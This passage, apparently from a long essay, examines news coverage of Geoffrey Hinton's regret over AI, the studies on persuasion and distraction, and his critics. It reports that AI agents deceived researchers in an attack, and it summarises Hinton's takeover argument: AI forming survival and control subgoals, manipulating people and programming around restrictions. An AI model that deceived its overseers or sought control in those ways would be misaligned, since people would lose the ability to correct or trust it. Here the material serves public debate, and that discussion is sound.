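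The content of a warning seems to matter much more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about extinction mobilised them least in every demographic group. Hinton's best-known warning is about extinction, so it would be useful to know whether his regret makes up for any of that theme's disadvantage.

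Extinction warnings can still have large effects on people who choose to listen. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and debate at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The audience was self-selected and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the public. But the shift occurred without a repentant inventor as the main draw, and newcomers accounted for nearly all of it, as they probably would if Hinton were the speaker.

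### Trust in AI scientists, and who has heard of them

Regret can add most to a warning when people think the speaker is competent but doubt his honesty. Americans see AI scientists roughly that way. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a national panel to rate scientists on five-point scales. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap in trustworthiness was more than twice as large, with AI scientists at 2.97 and scientists in general at 3.56.

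AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on unintended consequences, where scientists in general got 2.85. A pioneer who says that his work may have consequences he didn't intend is telling people something they already suspect. The survey doesn't show whether this would make him seem more honest than his colleagues or confirm people's low opinion of the whole profession, including him. It does suggest that people on the left and right would respond to him similarly, because political ideology explained only 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general.

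Most of these people may not know who Hinton is. In 2021, 72% of Americans could not name a living scientist, according to Science News. Even the heads of AI companies are less famous than the coverage suggests. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,000 adults polled in April were not familiar with Altman. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports a figure of 50% for Amodei from the same poll. No published poll seems to have asked about Hinton, but it would be surprising if he were much better known than Altman.

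Much of the audience, then, knows Hinton only as the "godfather of AI" and learns of his regret in the same line. These readers don't know that he was once optimistic, so they may not notice that he has changed his mind unless the article explains it. About half of Lynas's viewers guessed that he had converted, because a title card told them what he used to write about. A reader who learns in one sentence that a man invented AI and regrets it has much less information from which to infer a change of mind.

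### An experiment on regret

None of these studies separates the effect of a pioneer's regret from that of his expertise. An experiment could do so by keeping the pioneer and his warning the same and varying the text around them. Every participant would read a short article in which Hinton describes his work, explains that he used to think superintelligence was far away, and gives his argument about subgoals. Half of the articles would include his statement that he regrets a bit how fast AI is coming, and the other half an equally long remark about his career. Independently of this, half would open with a paragraph comparing him with Oppenheimer, and half with an equally long paragraph without the comparison. Because his change of mind would appear in all four versions, the experiment could measure the effect of regret separately from that of conversion, which was not possible with the Lynas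 clips.

Participants would then estimate the danger, say whether they support a specific law, and rate Hinton's knowledge and honesty separately. They would also restate his argument in their own words, since regret might make people trust him more and remember less of what he said. A fifth group would read an article on something else, to measure the effect of the warning by itself.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of regret on the usual 5% test, the four main groups together need about

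participants = 4 × (2.8 ÷ effect)²

with the effect in standard deviations. If regret does about as much as Lynas's conversion seems to have done in total, say 0.15, this comes to about 1,400 people. Finding out whether the Oppenheimer comparison strengthens or weakens the regret takes four times as many for an effect of the same size, or about 5,600. An experiment on the scale of the Lynas one could easily miss both.

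If regret raised both Hinton's honesty score and people's estimate of the danger, that would be decent support for the view that it persuades by proving sincerity. If it raised only the honesty score, people would be admiring him without believing him any more. The Oppenheimer comparison might work differently, by making the danger feel like a nuclear one regardless of what people think of Hinton. It probably wouldn't turn many Americans against him, since only 15% had an unfavourable view of Oppenheimer when YouGov asked in August 2023, a month after Nolan's film opened.

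Some participants would already know that Hinton has regrets, including some who read the version that doesn't mention them. The researchers could ask about this at the end and analyse those who hadn't known separately, or repeat the experiment with a less well-known pioneer.

Researchers should also question participants again after a month. In an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), students read articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible, for example, was attributed to either Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed many more opinions at first, but four weeks later, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, the credibility of the source no longer mattered. Any extra belief that Hinton's regret produces could fade in the same way. But those students read each article once, whereas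 newspapers have been reminding their readers of Hinton's regret since May 2023. To imitate that, researchers would have to send people several articles over a period of months.

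## Whether the story draws attention from the arguments and from other harms

Critics make three complaints about the coverage of Hinton's regret since May 2023. They say it dramatizes his conscience instead of explaining why he thinks AI could escape control, that it takes space from the harms AI already does and the people who warned about them earlier, and that it makes AI look like one scientist's responsibility instead of a matter for companies and governments. The same critic often makes all three complaints, but each could be true without the others.

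### Reasons and feelings in five reports

Five of the best-known reports of Hinton's warnings give a rough idea of whether readers get his reasons or only his feelings. They are Metz's New York Times article of 1 May 2023, the interview that CNN (2023) broadcast the next day, the CBS News account of his appearance on 60 Minutes that October, the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* from December 2024, and Ma's Fortune article of September 2026. Each had a prominent outlet or occasion, and together they span the period from his resignation to the days after the Senate briefing. They are not a representative sample, because none dates from 2025, all are in English, and most come from long interviews, which leave more room for reasons than short news items do.

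| Report | Why AI might escape control | Hinton's feelings about his work |
|---|---|---|
| Metz, May 2023 | Systems learn unexpected behaviour from their data, and people let them run code they have written | A part of him regrets it |
| CNN, May 2023 | A much smarter system could manipulate people and program its way round restrictions | Not discussed |
| CBS News, October 2023 | Systems could modify themselves by writing their own code | No regrets |
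| *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, December 2024 | Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and nobody programs the finished system | Wishes he had been concerned sooner |
| Ma, September 2026 | A system works out subgoals of its own, such as surviving and taking control | Absent from the headline and the opening |

All five reports give at least one reason, so the complaint is wrong about them if it means that readers learn only how Hinton feels. CNN's Jake Tapper didn't ask about regret. Hinton told CBS that he had no regrets, partly because AI could do so much good. He also said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew far more than any person, which suggested to him that they had a better way of learning.

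But most of the reasons are incomplete. To escape control, a system would need both the ability to get round people and a reason to try. When Tapper asked how AI could kill people, Hinton talked only about ability. He said a very intelligent system would be good at manipulation, having learned it from people, and would know how to program. A sceptical viewer could fairly wonder why a program would try to get round anything.

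Hinton's main answer is his argument about subgoals, which only Ma's article, of the five, explains. Its headline includes the claim that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". In the Nobel interview, he instead compares a chatbot to a child, who mostly copies the behaviour they see. Companies train chatbots on all the text they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, and he thinks no sensible parent would use those to teach a child to read.

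Hinton already had the argument about subgoals in 2023. Brown reported it that May in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, written for MIT's business school, which has a much smaller audience than CNN. The most widely seen coverage presented the argument less well than it could have. Metz's article put the regret near the beginning and the reasons much further down, and journalists who shortened the article tended to keep the regret.

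A much larger study gives the complaint some support. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Software labelled each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. The share that mentioned only a broad or unspecified threat from AI rose from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But the articles stop at the end of May 2023, so they include only the first month of the remorseful-inventor story, and they leave out the New York Times because it charges for access. Hinton can't have caused much of this increase and may have caused none.

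### The "redemption tour"

The dispute over earlier critics began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models, two years before ChatGPT. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes the sort of evidence that worried them. When researchers asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue "the white man worked as", it produced a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president. For "the Black man worked as", it produced "a pimp for 15 years". Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru set conditions for doing so and lost her job within days. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the team, lost her job in the aftermath.

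Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a contract to build vision software for military drones. She says the company forced her out, which it denies. By 2023 she was president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In the week of Hinton's resignation, Fast Company published *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, in which she called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks at a much earlier stage of their careers. She was sometimes in the same room as Hinton at Google but never saw him at a rally or heard him support the organisers.

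Whittaker's point was practical as well as personal, because people raise concerns inside a company only if they think it's safe. When a critic loses her job and the company's most respected scientist says nothing, her colleagues learn to keep quiet. In Whittaker's experience, women, and particularly women who aren't white, had raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI. She also objected that the public ignored them and then reacted to Hinton with "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

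Mitchell made a similar criticism, telling the Associated Press that she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). She called it a privilege to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of real women "to worry about something farther off".

There is good evidence that a few people dominate the coverage, but they did so long before Hinton expressed any regret. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and colleagues of 30 years of British and American news. It found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space and that women made up only 6% of the experts. In a small example on CNN, Tapper asked Hinton about Gebru and assumed she was a man until Hinton corrected him.

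### Hinton's reply about Gebru

Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton said their concerns were "rather different" from his, that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

This is a poor answer, because a scientist can object to the way a colleague lost her job without sharing her concerns. Hinton's remark about leaving first may explain why he kept quiet about his own worries, but it doesn't explain his silence about hers. Whittaker replied that leaving may be easier but isn't more effective, because employees who stay can refuse as a group to do the work.

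Hinton's comparison of the two dangers is more relevant. AI killing everyone would be worse than biased software, but the comparison also has to account for how likely each danger is, and Gebru could measure the one she warned about. In an earlier study, she and Joy Buolamwini found that facial-analysis software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men. Facial recognition has also led police to the wrong people. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff on a false match when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours.

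Three months later, Hinton gave Rolling Stone India a better explanation. He said he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her case because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. This is a respectable reason for not taking sides, although Whittaker would say that his silence still helped the company. Hinton repeated that a takeover by AI was the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

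He has since talked about present harms without much prompting. When his Nobel interviewer asked for the greatest risks from AI, he began with the short-term ones and spent about half of his answer on them. He said that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, because some people would lose their jobs while others got rich from the higher productivity. It is no longer fair to say that he ignores present harms, but his list differs from his critics' and is mainly about people misusing AI. He criticises releasing large models' weights, which he calls crazy because it makes misuse easier, but he doesn't mention how the industry treats its workers, such as the Kenyans who earned as little as $1.32 an hour watching videos of murder and child abuse to help train ChatGPT.

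### Vague warnings and specific ones

Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, objected less to Hinton's conduct than to the attention he was getting. In a May 2023 essay for the newsletter Disconnect, Marx granted that the story was attractive but argued that it "continues to distract us" from employers' growing power over their workers, the use of AI against marginalised communities and the damage to the environment. Marx also called AI that outwits people a fantasy, arguing that ChatGPT was nowhere near able to think. That part of the essay has aged badly, since OpenAI's agents deceived researchers in the Hugging Face attack. But Marx's complaint about the coverage doesn't depend on that part, because employers can use AI to watch and pressure their staff whether or not it ever becomes more intelligent than people.

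Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University who edits a journal on research ethics, compared Hinton's warning with Gebru's in West Hawaii Today (2023). Gebru and her co-authors had recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs before building a model, choosing and documenting the training data carefully, and looking for alternatives to ever larger models. Hinton had said it wasn't clear that anyone could solve the problem he described. Hosseini also thought Hinton had no right to talk of blowing the whistle, because a whistleblower reveals what a company is doing internally and Hinton had revealed nothing about Google. Both points were fair in May 2023. Hinton has since become more specific, though he still hasn't disclosed any secrets.

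Some people in the industry also call talk of extinction a distraction. Aidan Gomez helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and later founded Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton has invested. O'Brien quotes Gomez as saying that warnings of an "extinction-level event" harm "real pragmatic policy efforts". Whittaker, by contrast, wants people to look at the power of companies like Cohere. So even if Hinton received less attention, critics would still disagree about where it should go.

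### The prodigal son

Three years before Hinton left Google, Maria Farrell, a writer who has spent years working with digital rights groups, described the welcome that repentant insiders receive. Her essay "The Prodigal Techbro", in The Conversationalist (2020), takes its title from the biblical story of a son who spends his inheritance and comes home penniless to a feast, while the brother who stayed to work the farm never got one. Farrell's prodigal sons are technology executives and investors who discover that their former companies do harm. She writes that they get newspaper columns, book deals and money from think tanks, while activists who said the same thing ten years earlier, and never took money from Google or Facebook, are left out.

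Farrell thinks these executives leave out the most important part of the parable. The son wakes up starving in a pigsty, accepts that he has lost his position, and goes home to ask for work as a servant. She thinks the executives go straight from doing harm to being experts on preventing it, without saying that they were wrong and that people got hurt. She advises them to read what others have written, sit quietly at the back of meetings and pass on their invitations. Later that year, in *Story ate the world. I’m biting back* (2020), she made the same criticism of the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*. She wrote that the film put the people who had made the mess at the centre of the discussion about cleaning it up, and crowded out those who had suffered from it or wrecked their careers by speaking out.

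Hinton partly fits this description. He kept his money, became more famous, and went through no hardship. He admits that he came late to worrying about the risks, but he hasn't said that his work hurt anyone. Unlike the executives Farrell suspected of preparing their next careers, he was 75 and retiring. His warning also differs from theirs. Farrell's activists had been making the executives' argument for years, but Gebru hadn't been making Hinton's argument that AI could escape control. Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell and others wrote about that before he did, so they have the prior claim.

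Farrell's best argument is about incentives. She asks why anyone would do the right thing at the start if they could take the money first and become famous for repenting later. This is a real danger, but a cold welcome would give people who have already taken the money a good reason to say nothing. Someone trying to find out whether a technology is dangerous would rather hear from an insider late than never. As one of Farrell's readers pointed out, the father in the parable is right to celebrate, and the resentful brother is wrong. Farrell thinks that principle works well in religion but badly everywhere else.

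Journalists can interview both the late convert and the people who were right earlier, and some did. Whittaker's interview, Mitchell's remarks to the Associated Press and Rolling Stone's long article on Gebru and other women all responded to the attention Hinton was getting. The critics probably reached more people in those months than they would have if he had retired quietly, though they often had to spend part of the time talking about him.

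### Do extinction headlines reduce concern about other harms?

Marx's claim that the coverage distracts people is partly a claim about psychology, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics (AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits), or to a control group that read none. They took real headlines and used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

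Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The headlines about extinction worked as expected on fears of extinction, raising AI's rated capability of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The third experiment repeated each of the earlier measures:

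| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them, out of 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, out of 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates are above zero. With so many comparisons, a few can look significant by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected their results for the number of tests. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant. The one sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance and disappeared when they tried again with more people. The published figures for the third experiment imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way on that measure, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely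 than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs, at least in the short term. But the article's title is a little too confident. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

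The experiments don't test the story about Hinton. Participants saw headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, and no group read about a famous inventor who regretted his work. Participants could also rate themselves as very worried about everything, whereas newspaper editors and Senate committees have limited space and time and have to choose between issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals, but says that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

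There is some evidence from newspapers on whether other harms lose attention. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the 18 sites published an average of 132 articles about AI a month before ChatGPT and 842 afterwards. Specific dangers such as fraud became more prominent, as did vague ones. When coverage grows sixfold, a topic can lose some of its share and still get far more articles than before.

Even if regulators did neglect present harms after May 2023, it would be hard to blame Hinton. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines each step of the critics' common claim that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and so diverts attention from the harm AI does. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Hinton's change of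 mind fits this explanation, since chatbots were a large part of what alarmed him.

None of this addresses Whittaker's complaint about who gets heard, because people could be as concerned about discrimination as before and still never have heard of Gebru.

### Whom viewers blame

The complaint about responsibility has a well-known theory behind it. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the American political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished between episodic and thematic news. An episodic story shows an issue through a particular person or event, such as a family that has lost its home. A thematic story puts the issue in its wider context, for example with figures on housing costs or an account of changes in government policy. American television news was mostly episodic, because particular people and events make better pictures.

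Iyengar showed people news programmes that were the same except for one story, which was episodic for some viewers and thematic for others. He then asked them who or what caused the problem and who should solve it. Viewers more often held the poor themselves responsible after episodic stories about poverty, and more often named society or the government after thematic ones. The effect varied between issues, and viewers mostly blamed unemployment on the economy and the government whichever kind of story they had seen.

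A story about Hinton's conscience is episodic, so Iyengar's results suggest that it could lead people to think of AI as something a scientist did rather than something that companies sell and governments allow. The results may not carry over completely. The people in Iyengar's poverty stories were suffering from the problem, and viewers blamed them for their own misfortune, whereas Hinton appears as a maker of the technology, and blaming him for some of it is not a mistake. Viewers could also hold him responsible for the existence of AI and still think that the government should control it. And by late 2026, most readers had seen plenty of news about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so they may be more like Iyengar's viewers of unemployment stories, who already had a culprit in mind.

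Nobody seems to have tested this with a story about AI. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving people the same facts, told through either Hinton's life or the decisions of companies and regulators, and then asking them Iyengar's two questions.

### What Hinton asks for

In 2023 Hinton did little to direct attention to anyone else. When Tapper asked him what regulation should look like, he said he wasn't an expert and was "just a scientist who suddenly realized" that AI systems were getting smarter than people. He thought technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. His one political suggestion was that the United States and China might agree on preventing an AI takeover, because everybody would lose from it, as they would from a nuclear war. Whittaker's complaint that he distracted people from a handful of powerful corporations was reasonable at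 the time.

His position in September 2026 was different. Several leading companies had backed calls to slow development, and Ma reports that he thought this was better than nothing but not good enough. He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which doesn't let a company sell a new drug until the company has shown that it is safe and effective. Under such a system, the company has to supply the evidence and the government has to judge it, so neither could treat AI safety as a matter of one retired scientist's conscience.

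This still wouldn't satisfy Whittaker. Hinton says regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that its purpose isn't to stop people from developing things or getting rich by doing so. An independent evaluator might stop an unsafe model, but the same few companies would still decide what to build and whom it serves. His proposal puts much more responsibility on companies and governments than the stories about his regret do, but it leaves the companies with most of their power.

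### Getting an argument heard

The best defence of the story is that hardly anyone reads an argument that isn't tied to a person. For 15 years after Omohundro published his version of the argument about subgoals, mostly specialists and enthusiasts discussed it. In May 2023 Hinton appeared on the front page of the New York Times, and within hours Tapper was asking him on CNN how AI could kill people. CNN wouldn't have given that time to a paper on the goals of hypothetical machines. Viewers who tuned in for the troubled inventor also heard part of an argument, that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and could think about it for themselves.

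Most people can't fully check a technical argument, and they have to choose which ones deserve an hour of their time. It is sensible to choose one that a leading expert has changed his mind about. A named person can also answer questions and admit mistakes in public, as Hinton eventually did about radiologists.

The Senate briefing of September 2026 is the best example of fame giving someone a chance to explain an argument. Senators invited Hinton because of who he is, but he told the Atlantic afterwards that the comparison with drug regulation was what impressed them. That is an argument about policy, and it would be just as good if he had never felt any regret. The briefing was closed and this is his own account, so nobody outside the room can be sure how many senators were persuaded, but the discussion had moved well beyond his regret to policy.

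Personal drama has also helped critics of present harms. Gebru's paper became famous far beyond her field largely because of how she lost her job. Rolling Stone tells her story much as other journalists have told Hinton's, with a late-night tweet announcing that Google had fired her and a stranger writing to ask whether she is OK. Readers who came for her dismissal learned how a language model picks up prejudice from its training data. If this is a legitimate way to get her argument heard, it is hard to object in principle when Hinton does the same.

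### Answering the man

When the story centers on Hinton, opponents can criticize him without addressing his argument. Jensen Huang did this when he brought up Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which has no bearing on whether a capable system would seek control. If people know the argument only as Hinton's, it loses support whenever he turns out to be wrong about something else.

Hinton's warnings can also lose support because of his politics. After an interview in October 2026, Common Dreams ran the headline *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026). Hinton also warned in the interview that AI might cause human extinction, but the headline left that out. Walter, Ophir and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans on the left and the right had fairly similar views of AI scientists, and Hinton's warnings need support from both sides if Congress is to act on them.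 The headline gives Republicans a reason to ignore him that has nothing to do with AI.

Some critics who object to the focus on Hinton also discuss who is worried instead of whether the worry is justified. Whittaker suggested that Hinton isn't afraid of present harms because he has millions of dollars and investments in AI companies, and that he fears superintelligence because men like him would no longer be the most powerful people in the world. Rumman Chowdhury, who led a team at Twitter that tested its algorithms for bias, told Rolling Stone that people who worry about extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape other problems. Both may be right about why such people notice one danger before another, but a rich man's fear can still be justified, just as Gebru's findings about facial recognition would be correct whatever her reasons for looking.

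Whittaker also gave Fast Company an argument about the danger itself. She said there was no evidence of consciousness in these models and that people "can still unplug the servers". Hinton's argument doesn't require consciousness, since a system can pursue subgoals without feeling anything, but unplugging is a serious objection. He had answered it that same week at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he said that systems that had read everything Machiavelli wrote would know how to manipulate people, and that even if they couldn't pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Whittaker and Hinton could have usefully argued about whether people could switch off a system that is good at talking them out of it, but Fast Company's next question was whether the fear was a distraction.
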